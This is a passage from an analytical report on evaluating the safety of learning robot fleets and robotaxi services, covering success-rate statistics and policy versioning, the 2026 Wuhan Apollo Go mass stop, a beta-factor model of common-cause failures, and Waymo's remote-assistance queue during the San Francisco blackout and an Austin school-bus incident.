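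The 1.3% covers only faults local to particular robots. The team's model of recovery leaves out failures of the shared cloud service or the link, either of which could stop all 96 robots together. A five-minute outage would lose 96 × 5/60 = 8 robot-hours, about as much as the day's 30 incidents combined. Even the local faults were not all independent. Robots 44 to 47 stopped within two minutes of one another when their host computing ran out of memory, and they didn't return before the run ended. The 1.3% is good evidence that the fleet can cope with robots failing a few at a time, but little evidence of how it would cope with losing its cloud.

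### What 120 trials can establish

The team tested each finished policy on two robots that had supplied no training data. Each robot made 60 attempts, and nobody intervened.

| Task | Robots in training | Successes before fleet learning | Successes after fleet learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 118 of 120 (98.3%) | 119 of 120 (99.2%) |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 118 of 120 (98.3%) |
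| Charging a phone | 16 | 72 of 120 (60.0%) | 117 of 120 (97.5%) |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 98 of 120 (81.7%) | 112 of 120 (93.3%) |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 95 of 120 (79.2%) | 118 of 120 (98.3%) |

Sun and colleagues report a gain in phone packing from 86.7% to 98.3%, comparing training on 16 robots with training on nearly 100. The gain is larger when measured from the starting policy. The flower policy has the highest score, but fleet learning raised its successes only from 118 to 119.

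A score of 119 out of 120 also leaves more doubt than it seems to. The team used the Wilson method to calculate 95% confidence intervals. For an observed success rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96, the limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 119/120 and n = 120, this comes to (0.9917 + 0.0160 ± 0.0228)/1.0320, or 95.4% to 99.9%. The true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 680 to one in 22. For a fleet making 24 attempts a minute, that range runs from one failure every half hour to about one a minute.

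Phone packing reached 95.0% with 64 robots and 98.3% with 96, but the intervals overlap (89.5% to 97.7% and 94.1% to 99.5%), so the last 32 robots may have added little. The overall benefit of a larger fleet is much clearer, since training with only four robots gave 50.8%.

### Two robots out of thousands

The Wilson interval treats the 120 attempts as independent, with the same chance of success each time. This is reasonable for estimating how well the policy works on the two test robots. A factory that buys a robot wants to know how well the policy will work on that robot, and for that purpose the sample size is two robots.

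Suppose the policy works well on most robots but badly on a fraction f of them, perhaps because their cameras sit at a slightly different angle. The chance that it works well on both of two robots picked at random is (1 − f)². If it works badly on one robot in ten, this chance is 81%, so the test will probably miss the problem. Thousands more attempts on the same two robots wouldn't help. To have a 95% chance of including at least one affected robot, an evaluator would need to test 29, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

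The experiment shows signs that individual robots differ. One phone-charging policy, trained with human corrections on eight robots, succeeded 43 times out of 60 on one test robot and 28 times out of 60 on the other. If both robots had the same true success rate, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one comparison in a hundred. But the team published more than 50 such pairs of scores, so this one could still be luck. The best policies scored almost the same on both robots.

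Success rates also varied among the training robots. In the 96-robot run, robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their attempts, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs. Differences between the tables or the operators may explain part of this, and the policy was changing throughout the day. A better test would freeze one version of the policy and spread the same 120 attempts over 30 robots that were not used in training, with four attempts each. It would measure the overall success rate about as precisely and give the evaluator a much better chance of finding a bad unit.

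### Giving the tested policy a version number

A learning fleet can quickly replace the policy version under test. Each fleet-learning run lasted seven to eight hours. If a run completed its full schedule of 10,000 training steps, with an update every 500, it produced 20 versions, or one every 21 to 24 minutes. Packing a phone takes two to three minutes, so 60 attempts take a test robot two to three hours, not counting resets. If the fleet kept learning during the test, it would be five to eight versions ahead by the end.

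In AgiBot's earlier systems, robots can run different versions of the policy at the same time because each one downloads the new version and switches to it between attempts. Wang and colleagues found that half of these downloads took no more than 38 seconds and 99% took no more than 55. But a robot that has just started making tea, which takes three to five minutes, will finish with the old version while its neighbour starts with the new one.

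In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the policy runs on a pool of servers, so a robot's successive requests can go to different machines. In principle, one robot could receive actions from two versions of the policy within a single attempt. The system attaches a version number to every reply, so investigators should be able to tell afterwards which version produced a particular movement.

The phone-packing policy's 98.3% success rate is therefore incomplete information on its own. A useful test record would also give the policy's version number, the test date, the robots used, and the period when that version was in service. If a robot hurt somebody at 11:00 and investigators tested the policy in use at 15:00, they could be testing a different version from the one the robot was running.

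### A certificate for a policy that keeps learning

Learning during deployment changes a product after its type approval and can make it worse. In the phone-packing task, every fleet learning run began with the same policy, which succeeded 79.2% of the time. Learning with 96 robots raised the success rate to 98.3%, but learning with eight lowered it to 70.8%. The team suggests that small fleets may not collect a wide enough variety of successes to match the failures they encounter.

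The timing of updates also mattered. With 16 robots, updating every 500 training steps led to 86.7% success, while updating every 100 steps led to 75.0%, which is below the starting policy's success rate. Evaluators could infer little about any of these results from a certificate for the starting policy. A certificate for the learning method would have to specify at least the fleet size and the interval between updates.

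An operator could keep a certificate valid by having all the robots use the approved policy until a new version passed a test, while they continued to supply experience for training. This would probably slow learning, because the method works by correcting the failures of the policy in use. When the team lengthened the update interval to 1,500 steps, the success rate fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, and approval could take far longer than 1,500 steps.

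Testing each version would also produce many wrong decisions. Suppose a new version must succeed in at least 118 of 120 attempts, the score the phone-packing policy achieved. A version with a true success rate of 98.3% would fail this test about 32% of the time, and one whose true rate had fallen to 95% would still pass about 6% of the time. The operator could reduce both errors by running more attempts, but each version would take longer to approve.

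The authority could instead approve the procedure for releasing new versions to the fleet. It would examine who can release a version, how many robots receive it first, and how quickly the operator can restore the old one. This is a system-level evaluation, because the servers, the training software and the operators' labels all affect the result. Inspectors could still certify each robot's emergency stop and its on-board limits on speed and force. As with the warehouse planners, that certificate would remain valid after policy updates only if the updates couldn't alter those protections.

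### Whether a success rate measures safety

The success rates measure whether the robots finished their tasks. A robot fails at arranging flowers if it moves the vase by more than two centimetres, and at assembling the stool if it pokes the table. In three of the five tasks, it fails if it makes no progress for more than eight seconds. None of the listed criteria concerns people near the arms. A robot could therefore count as a success if it packed the box correctly but swung an elbow through the space where an operator usually stands, and another could count as a failure because it stopped for nine seconds when somebody's hand was in the way.

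The same labels determine what the policy learns. If a robot makes a risky movement in a successful attempt, the policy learns to imitate it, and the next update can pass it on to every robot. The policy doesn't learn from a sensible pause if the attempt then fails. The operators were watching for danger and may well have stopped some unsafe attempts, but a success label doesn't record how safely the robot moved. Wang and colleagues list the lack of explicit treatment of safety as a limitation of their method.

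Success still has some bearing on safety, since a robot that drops fewer screwdrivers is less likely to hit someone with one. But a safety evaluation has to count dangerous events, such as contact with a person, excessive force or a late stop. These should be much rarer than failed tasks, so measuring them takes many more attempts. If an event never occurs in n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. After 120 attempts without an injury, the limit is about one injury in 40 attempts.

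Even if nobody was hurt in any of the 9,834 attempts in the long run, the limit would be about one injury in 3,300 attempts. At that rate, a fleet making 24 attempts a minute could still injure somebody about every two and a quarter hours. The attempts also used several successive policy versions, so they would be weaker evidence about the last version than the same number of attempts with that version alone.

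## The Wuhan outage: a robotaxi fleet that stopped together

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about a hundred driverless taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan in central China, many of them in the middle of a lane. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu. A robot that packs phones at a table can usually stop without endangering anyone, but a car that stops on an elevated ring road can be hit by the traffic behind it.

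Wuhan police began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Traffic officials and Apollo Go staff went out to the cars. Police said the next day that passengers had got out safely and no one was injured, as Firstpost's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure* reported. They preliminarily attributed the outage to a "system failure". The usual figure of at least 100 stopped cars comes from a traffic officer in an online video, whom Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cited. iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), written a hundred days later, gives a figure of 80 to 100 cars on the second and third ring roads and other main routes.

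Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road. His trip of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Customer service didn't answer, and after half an hour a recorded message in the car cited a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. iFeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) quotes another passenger, who pressed the emergency button several times, was cut off each time, and needed more than 20 phone calls to reach anyone.

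Online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis. iFeng reported several such collisions, but the police don't seem to have published a count.

### The missing explanation

As of early December, neither Baidu nor the city appears to have published a cause for the outage. On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said that the city would publish the results of its investigation. Consumer Daily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) reported in September that Apollo Go had still disclosed neither the cause nor the corrections it had made.

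Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that because so many cars stopped at once, they had more likely lost contact with Baidu's remote computers than had a fault in their driving software. But a bad map could also stop every copy of the software at once, and Apollo Go had already suspended service in August 2024 over a map fault. The analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) left both possibilities open.

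Passengers' accounts support Zhu's explanation. Apollo Go mentioned the network in its own messages. Lu's car pulled off the main carriageway after the emergency line responded, so that car could still drive and may have been waiting for an instruction. The public mobile network was probably working, since passengers were ringing the police. This suggests the fault was in Baidu's servers or the cars' connections to them. By July, iFeng was reporting as fact, without naming a source, that the cars had lost their cloud link and stopped where they were. The explanation is plausible, but nobody with access to the logs has confirmed it.

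The cars' own records might not be enough to confirm it. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, lists a mandatory standard for storing automated-driving data that took effect in January. A car's recorder could show when the car lost contact and what it did next, but if a server failed, the reason would be in the server's logs.

### One stopped car and a hundred

When an automated driving system (the hardware and software that drive the car) can't continue, it should bring the car to a stable stopped state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. For a single car, stopping in the lane may be the least bad choice, because other drivers can steer around it, the passenger can reach customer service, and a crew can come to move it.

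In a hypothetical example, an operator has ten crews, and each crew takes 20 minutes to reach and move a car. If one car stops, it blocks its lane for 20 minutes. If a hundred cars stop together, the crews need ten rounds to clear them, so the first ten cars wait 20 minutes and the last ten wait 200. The average wait is 110 minutes, and the total blockage is 11,000 car-minutes, 550 times the blockage from one stopped car.

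If each minute a stopped car spends in a live lane carries the same small chance of a rear-end collision, the expected number of collisions also rises 550-fold. Traffic slows in a jam, which would prevent some of these collisions. But the jam also delays recovery crews and ambulances, while passengers queue for the same phone line.

If a lost connection did cause the stops, an evaluator could have found this behaviour by cutting one car's connection on a test track. The car would have braked smoothly and hit nothing, so the evaluator might well have recorded a pass. The result would seem alarming only if the evaluator knew that the other cars in the city depended on the same servers.

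A lost link would also mean that the fleet had broken up into separate decision-makers, in the sense of Al-Husseini and colleagues' model. About a hundred cars would then have independently decided to stop in the road, probably because they shared a fallback rule. Neither "one agent" nor "a hundred independent agents" would fully describe a fleet whose cars decided separately but followed the same rule.

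### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a standard way to describe common-cause failures, the beta-factor model, which came out of nuclear safety work in the 1970s. It splits each unit's failure rate λ into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part covers failures that affect one unit at a time. The second covers common-cause failures, and β is their fraction of the total.

Take 1,000 units, each of which stops 0.01 times a day, or once in 100 days.

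| | No shared cause (β = 0) | One tenth shared (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops per unit per day | 0.01 | 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.01 |
| Scattered stops per day | 10 | 9 |
| Stops of the whole fleet | Effectively never | Once in 1,000 days |
| Average stops per day, all causes | 10 | 9 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 10 |
| Standard deviation of daily stops | About 3 | About 32 |

A car can be expected to stop ten times in 1,000 days whether or not the fleet's stops have a shared cause. With a shared cause, one of those ten stops happens at the same moment as every other car's, but the car's own stop count doesn't show this, so an evaluator has to compare when different cars stopped. Two given cars stop on the same day about once in 10,000 days without a shared cause and about once in 925 days with one, so an evaluator who watched only those two cars would need years to notice the difference.

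The limit of ten recovery crews makes the difference clearer. Scattered stops block 9 × 20 = 180 car-minutes a day. A stop of all 1,000 cars takes a hundred rounds of recovery and blocks 1,010,000 car-minutes, or 1,010 a day averaged over 1,000 days. The fleet-wide stop accounts for a tenth of the individual car stops but about 85% of the obstruction. A real operator would reduce that share by calling in help or restarting many cars remotely, but to bring it down to a tenth, it would have to clear a thousand cars as quickly as it normally clears one.

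The model's assumption that a shared cause stops every unit may not fit Wuhan. An AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's page puts the city's fleet at more than 1,000 cars in late 2024, in which case roughly a tenth stopped. But according to *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, Apollo Go has only "hundreds of vehicles" across more than a dozen cities.

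In a more general version of the model, each unit has a probability p of stopping when the shared event occurs. If the event comes once in 100 days and p is 0.1, each unit's shared rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, as before, and β is still 0.1. But about 100 cars stop at a time, and the ten crews limit the obstruction from these events to about 110 car-minutes a day. An operator could get this result by dividing the fleet among ten independent groups of servers, each of which fails once in 1,000 days. Outages would happen ten times as often as with the single cloud, but the total obstruction from them would fall by almost nine tenths, an improvement that a single-car test couldn't detect either.

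The real rate of such outages is hard to estimate. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) dates Apollo Go's driverless service in Wuhan to August 2022, so there was one stop on this scale in about 1,300 days. If the underlying rate was constant, its 95% confidence interval runs from one stop every eight months to one every 140 years. Adding cars does little to narrow the interval, because an outage in a shared cloud is one event no matter how many cars it affects. The fleet and its software also changed greatly over those years, which weakens the estimate further.

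High mileage therefore offers little reassurance about shared failures. By mid-2026, Apollo Go had driven more than 240 million kilometres without a driver. In November, Baidu's co-founder Robin Li said its safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC…* (2026). If that figure is based on injuries or crashes per kilometre, the Wuhan outage would barely affect it.

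### Suspended service and frozen permits

Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on 1 April that no cars in Wuhan were taking orders. Early accounts conflict. Customer service told Wang that operations had resumed, while TechNode described a gradual return. But at the end of April, The Star reported that the service was suspended during the investigation, and in June Wang described rows of covered cars in a Wuhan car park. Apollo Go had also stopped in other cities. By late June it was running again in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen, but not in Nanjing or Hefei.

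In April, three national agencies met officials from the cities with robotaxis and called for local safety reviews. On 29 April, Bloomberg cited unnamed people who said that China had stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves without needing a human to intervene, and that companies therefore could not enlarge their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities. Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* said that the news agency could not immediately verify this. Two of Baidu's rivals, Pony AI and WeRide, said their existing services were running normally. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), also based on unnamed sources, reported in July that the review had ended in late June and that some cities were gradually issuing permits again.

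If Baidu's servers caused the outage, the outage is not evidence about how often Pony AI's or WeRide's servers fail. Regulators still had reason to worry that rival fleets would also stop together after a failure. Pausing growth was a reasonable precaution, because the harm from a mass stop can rise faster than the number of cars.

In early August, people in Wuhan could again order cars in the economic development zone and the districts of Caidian and Hanyang. Consumer Daily found that rides worked in the development zone, while some users in Caidian waited a long time without getting a car. The service avoided the busy city centre, which would limit the harm from another mass stop even if Baidu hadn't fixed the cause. On 18 August, Apollo Go updated its terms to list network failures, lost communication and power failures among the known risks that passengers accept when they order, but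 other drivers who come up behind a stopped robotaxi haven't agreed to those terms.

### Was stopping in the lane the required response?

Some people in the industry think the cars did what they should. Consumer Daily quotes an insider as saying that they had probably met an unexpected condition and triggered a safety check, a deliberate strategy for keeping people safe. The insider compared this with Waymo's cars in San Francisco, which stopped during a power cut in December 2025, and said this response was mandatory there for Level 4 vehicles.

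Stopping in place is sometimes right. If a car's software may be corrupt or its sensors disagree, changing lanes could be more dangerous than standing still, and an elevated road may have no shoulder to pull onto. The insider is right that a car must reach a safe state when it can't continue. But losing the network doesn't damage a car's cameras or brakes, so it is doubtful that a lost connection should count as a reason the car can't continue.

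China's industry ministry had already described a better way to stop in its February 2026 draft rules for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. If the human doesn't respond, the car can move out of the way of traffic before it stops, according to Caixin Global's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026).

A final draft of the rules for Level 3 and Level 4 followed in June. 王 reports that the draft allows remote assistance, in which a distant person gives the car information or advice, but the automated driving system must not rely on it to drive. If communication becomes unstable or the help fails, the car must respond sensibly using its own computers, for example by making a safe stop. 王 takes this to include slowing down and pulling over, though an operator might argue that a stop in the lane also qualifies.

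China issued the standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July. It takes effect in July 2027, so it didn't bind Baidu at the time of the outage. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* summarises the standard's benchmark as safety no lower than that of a qualified and attentive driver. If the cars stopped because they had lost their connection, they fell well short of that benchmark, because a competent driver whose phone loses its signal on a ring road keeps driving or leaves at the next exit.

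Supervision rules may push designers the other way. Shanghai's October 2026 measures for test and demonstration vehicles require one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with approval. A car that has lost contact has no remote supervisor, so a cautious designer could conclude that it should stop as soon as possible.

Even if every car can pull over without help, evaluators need to test many cars together. An emergency bay on an elevated road may have room for only one vehicle. If the first robotaxi takes it, a second following the same rule finds it full and stops in the lane. A serial-number rule, like the one for the two robots at the narrow door, could send some of the cars to a different exit.

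Shanghai requires operators to send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. An operator with ten crews could do this for one car. If a hundred cars stopped together and each crew took 20 minutes per car, the operator would meet the deadline for only ten.

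## Waymo's remote helpers: the San Francisco blackout and the Austin school bus

A robotaxi can also stop because its remote helpers are too busy to answer. This happened to many of Waymo's cars in San Francisco during a power cut on 20 December 2025. Three weeks later, in Austin, Texas, a remote helper gave a Waymo car the wrong answer, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

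Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. In February 2026 it had more than 3,000 cars in six American cities.

### How a car asks for help

That month, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they use remote staff to support self-driving vehicles. Most said their staff provide remote assistance but don't drive the vehicles. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the helpers at Aurora, a driverless-truck company, to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

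According to Ryan McNamara's reply to the senator on Waymo's behalf, the car starts the exchange by sending a question when its driving software meets an ambiguous situation. The system passes the question to an available agent certified for that kind of request. The agent looks at the scene and answers, usually within seconds. The car then uses or rejects the answer, and the agent returns to a common pool to await a question from any other car.

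Waymo's remote agents answer questions as simple as whether the cabin is clean, and they also suggest paths around obstacles. They don't watch particular cars. A senior team in the United States handles collisions and calls from the police. After a Waymo car hit a pupil near a school in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents.

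About 70 agents are on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. Roughly half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Waymo's cars make more than 400,000 paid trips a week, so each agent covers about 34 new trips an hour.

This works as long as cars request help rarely and at different times. Suppose the fleet sends an average of 50 requests a minute and each takes an agent one minute. If the cars send requests independently, the number per minute has a standard deviation of about 7 (the square root of 50), and more than 70 arrive in well under 1% of minutes. Waymo plans its staffing using past requests by city and time of day, along with projected trips and mileage. Staffing based on these forecasts can cover ordinary variation but offers much less protection when one event makes hundreds of cars request help at once.

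Outsiders can't check how close Waymo usually is to that limit. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their helpers intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's staff. McNamara argues that the raw number is not material to judging the driving software, because the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. He may be right about driving skill, but the number of questions also determines how many agents the service needs, so a safety evaluator would still want it.

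The companies were more open about transmission delays. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to its centres abroad. May Mobility, a smaller robotaxi company, reported 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance.

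A car moving at 30 miles an hour travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. That delay matters a great deal if a remote operator is steering, but very little if the car is stopped at a junction waiting for a yes or no.

### When the helper takes the controls

Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a badly placed car so that they can move it without waiting for the police or a field crew. Karen Steakley, replying for Tesla, describes this as a last resort. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can't drive it faster than 10.

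Waymo has no equivalent to remote driving. Its closest tool lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, and as of February nobody had used it outside training. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes what can happen without remote driving. A Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and a police officer had to get in and drive it out of the way.

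Home robots may need remote control for ordinary work. When 1X opened orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, it planned to have its staff remotely operate the robot for chores it hadn't yet learned, at times agreed with the owner. During these sessions, the operator chooses the movements. An evaluator who tested the robot's own software would learn little about how safely the robot handles a pan of hot water under remote control, beyond any limits on force and speed that the software still enforces.

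Remote driving also occupies one person for as long as the machine is moving. It is useful for getting a single car out of an ambulance's way, but when many cars stop at once, it could occupy all the staff even faster than answering questions does.

### The evening of the blackout

The San Francisco blackout began with a substation fire and affected 130,000 homes and businesses, Fortune reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns, but the software sometimes requests confirmation from a remote helper that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and slowed the answers.

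Waymo at first refused to say how many cars had stalled. At a public meeting on 9 January, its representative told state regulators that the figures were trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo (2026) released them three weeks later in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. Signals started failing at around noon, and for the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, requests for remote help rose well above normal and agents took longer to answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. The filing doesn't explain why the surge came when it did. The sun had set a few minutes before five, so darkness may have made it harder for the cars to recognise unlit signals, or traffic may have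 been heavier.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, since a car stuck in traffic for two minutes counts too. Only 829 cars were there, so when SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, it must have been counting stops.

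SFCTA also reports that at least three of the cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers trying to get stopped cars moved also had to queue. They called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports a wait of 53 minutes on one call.

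### How the queue grows

A simple model with invented rates shows how a surge of requests can leave cars stopped in the street. Suppose 400 cars are driving in the blackout area, and each sends a confirmation request every three minutes while it is moving. Together they send 400/3, or about 133, requests a minute. If all 70 agents work on these requests and each request takes one minute, the agents answer 70 a minute. In the first minute, the backlog grows by 133 − 70 = 63 requests.

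If it went on growing at that rate, about 3,800 cars would be waiting after an hour, which is more than Waymo's whole fleet. But a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't ask anything new. If B cars are waiting, only 400 − B are still driving and sending requests, so after another minute the backlog is:

B(new) = B + (400 − B)/3 − 70

| Minute | New requests | Answers | Cars without an answer at the end |
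|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 70 | 63 |
| 2 | 112 | 70 | 106 |
| 3 | 98 | 70 | 134 |
| 5 | 83 | 70 | 165 |
| 10 | 72 | 70 | 187 |
| Eventually | 70 | 70 | 190 |

The number of stopped cars levels off at 190, because the 210 still driving send requests exactly as fast as the agents can answer them. Agents are handling requests from 70 of the stopped cars, and the other 120 are waiting in line. The average stop lasts 190/70, or about 2.7 minutes.

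In this model, the agents can keep no more than 210 cars driving, however many are in the area. With 280 cars, 210 are driving, 70 are getting an answer and none is waiting in line. Each car above 280 makes the line one car longer. In a trial with 100 cars, stops would be short and some agents would be idle, so the operator might reasonably conclude that the service could cope with a blackout. Real requests arrive unevenly, so some cars would have to wait even below 280.

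The real surge was milder than the modeled one. Waymo's cars took eleven hours to record 1,593 stops, which the model's cars would reach in about half an hour. However, in the model all 70 agents serve San Francisco, although cars in other cities needed them too, and no stopped car blocks another.

### Operations, software and the missing fallback

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

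Waymo's timeline largely supports this. The cars coped with dark signals for hours, and the trouble began when the remote helpers' answers slowed. Waymo then took about 55 minutes to suspend the service. In the model, the backlog reaches 90% of its final size in six minutes, so a manager who waits for clear evidence of a problem will probably act too late. Even after a suspension, the streets take time to clear because the cars have to get past more dark signals on their way out.

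The software also contributed. McNamara writes that a car that loses contact with its helpers can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. But in the blackout, at least some cars were still in contact when no agent was free to respond, and Waymo told the commission that cars requesting help with a dark signal wait until an agent responds. An engineer would not have found this problem by disconnecting one car from the network, because it should have pulled over safely, or by testing it connected on a quiet day, because an agent would have answered in seconds.

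Aurora's rule is better on this point. If no helper responds for any reason, including busy staff or a broken link, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A car at a city junction would have fewer places to go. According to its reply, Zoox monitors how busy its helpers are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if the helpers have too much to do. In the model, keeping 120 of the 400 cars out of the area would remove the line.

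Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car arguably belongs in Level 3 rather than Level 4 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for help in a way a human driver wouldn't. On that reading, the missing fallback affects whether the car counts as fully self-driving.

Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, also suggested that Waymo might have managed the queue badly, but called this speculation. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Suppose car A is waiting at a junction, car B has stopped behind it, and both have asked for help. If an agent answers B first, B still can't move, so the agent's time is wasted. The agents need to answer A first, but a system that treats each car as independent has no basis for putting A first. Waymo has not published enough about its queue to show whether this happened.

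Treating cars separately also means that remote helpers answer the same question many times. One resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the junction outside his apartment. If all five had sent requests about the same dark traffic signal, five helpers might each have spent a minute establishing the same fact.

Waymo's main correction reduces this repetition. Its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives every car there the context to cross dark signals with fewer questions. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Waymo's director of product management as saying that cars told of a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo has also added an alert for sudden rises in questions about dark signals. It says the confirmation checks date from its early deployment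 and worked during smaller outages, so the rule that failed was designed for a smaller fleet.

The blackout mark should shorten the queue considerably. But if someone marks the wrong district, or nobody removes the mark when the power returns, it would mislead every car there, just as a wrong map entry would. Cars that can see a working red light should still obey it, but that needs testing, as does the procedure for setting and removing the mark.

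Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for its new rules to address. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should require some proof that the company would handle an earthquake properly. This seems fair, because the corrections are specific to dark traffic lights, and in an earthquake the cars would request remote help with different problems, such as rubble, closed bridges and people in the road.

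### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

In Austin, remote staff were available and the exchange went as designed until the agent answered. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 7:55 am on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, signals that require drivers to stop under Texas law.

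An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

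The board has not said what the agent saw, how long the answer took, or how many other requests were waiting. A passing car may have blocked the view of the bus. The image may have been too poor to show the lights, or the agent may have misread it or pressed the wrong button. Better cameras would help with some of these problems, and better training or a better screen would help with others.

Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither a missing licence nor a delay seems the most probable explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's agents without American licences work in the Philippines. The car had already stopped for the bus when it sent the agent its question, so a delay of a fraction of a second should have made no difference. Ignorance of the law doesn't seem to have been the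 problem either, since the question was about what the bus was doing.

The January case is separate from a fault that Waymo had already corrected. In autumn 2025, its cars passed several stopped school buses because their software wrongly classified them as being in the bus's way and made them move, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo finished updating the cars in November. In January, the car stopped correctly and moved off after a person gave it false information.

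The NTSB's investigation is still open. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the board added a 25 March incident to it. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months, and none appears to have come out by early December 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the federal car-safety regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo cars on 9 November because most of the school-bus violations had occurred after the November 2025 correction. It is not yet clear how many of those later violations involved an agent's answer.

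### Why the car accepted the answer

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. McNamara writes that the car can reject suggestions and that Waymo checks this with every software release. Zoox goes further and says its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". Markey's office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances.

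The car may well be able to check some kinds of advice with its own sensors. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. McNamara gives an example of this. But the car requests help with a bus's signals when its sensors can't determine whether they are on, so it can't easily use those same sensors to overrule the reply. The Waymo car would probably have braked if a child had stepped in front of it, so its protection against collisions may have been intact. It still drove past a bus that was loading children, which the law forbids because a driver may see a child too late.

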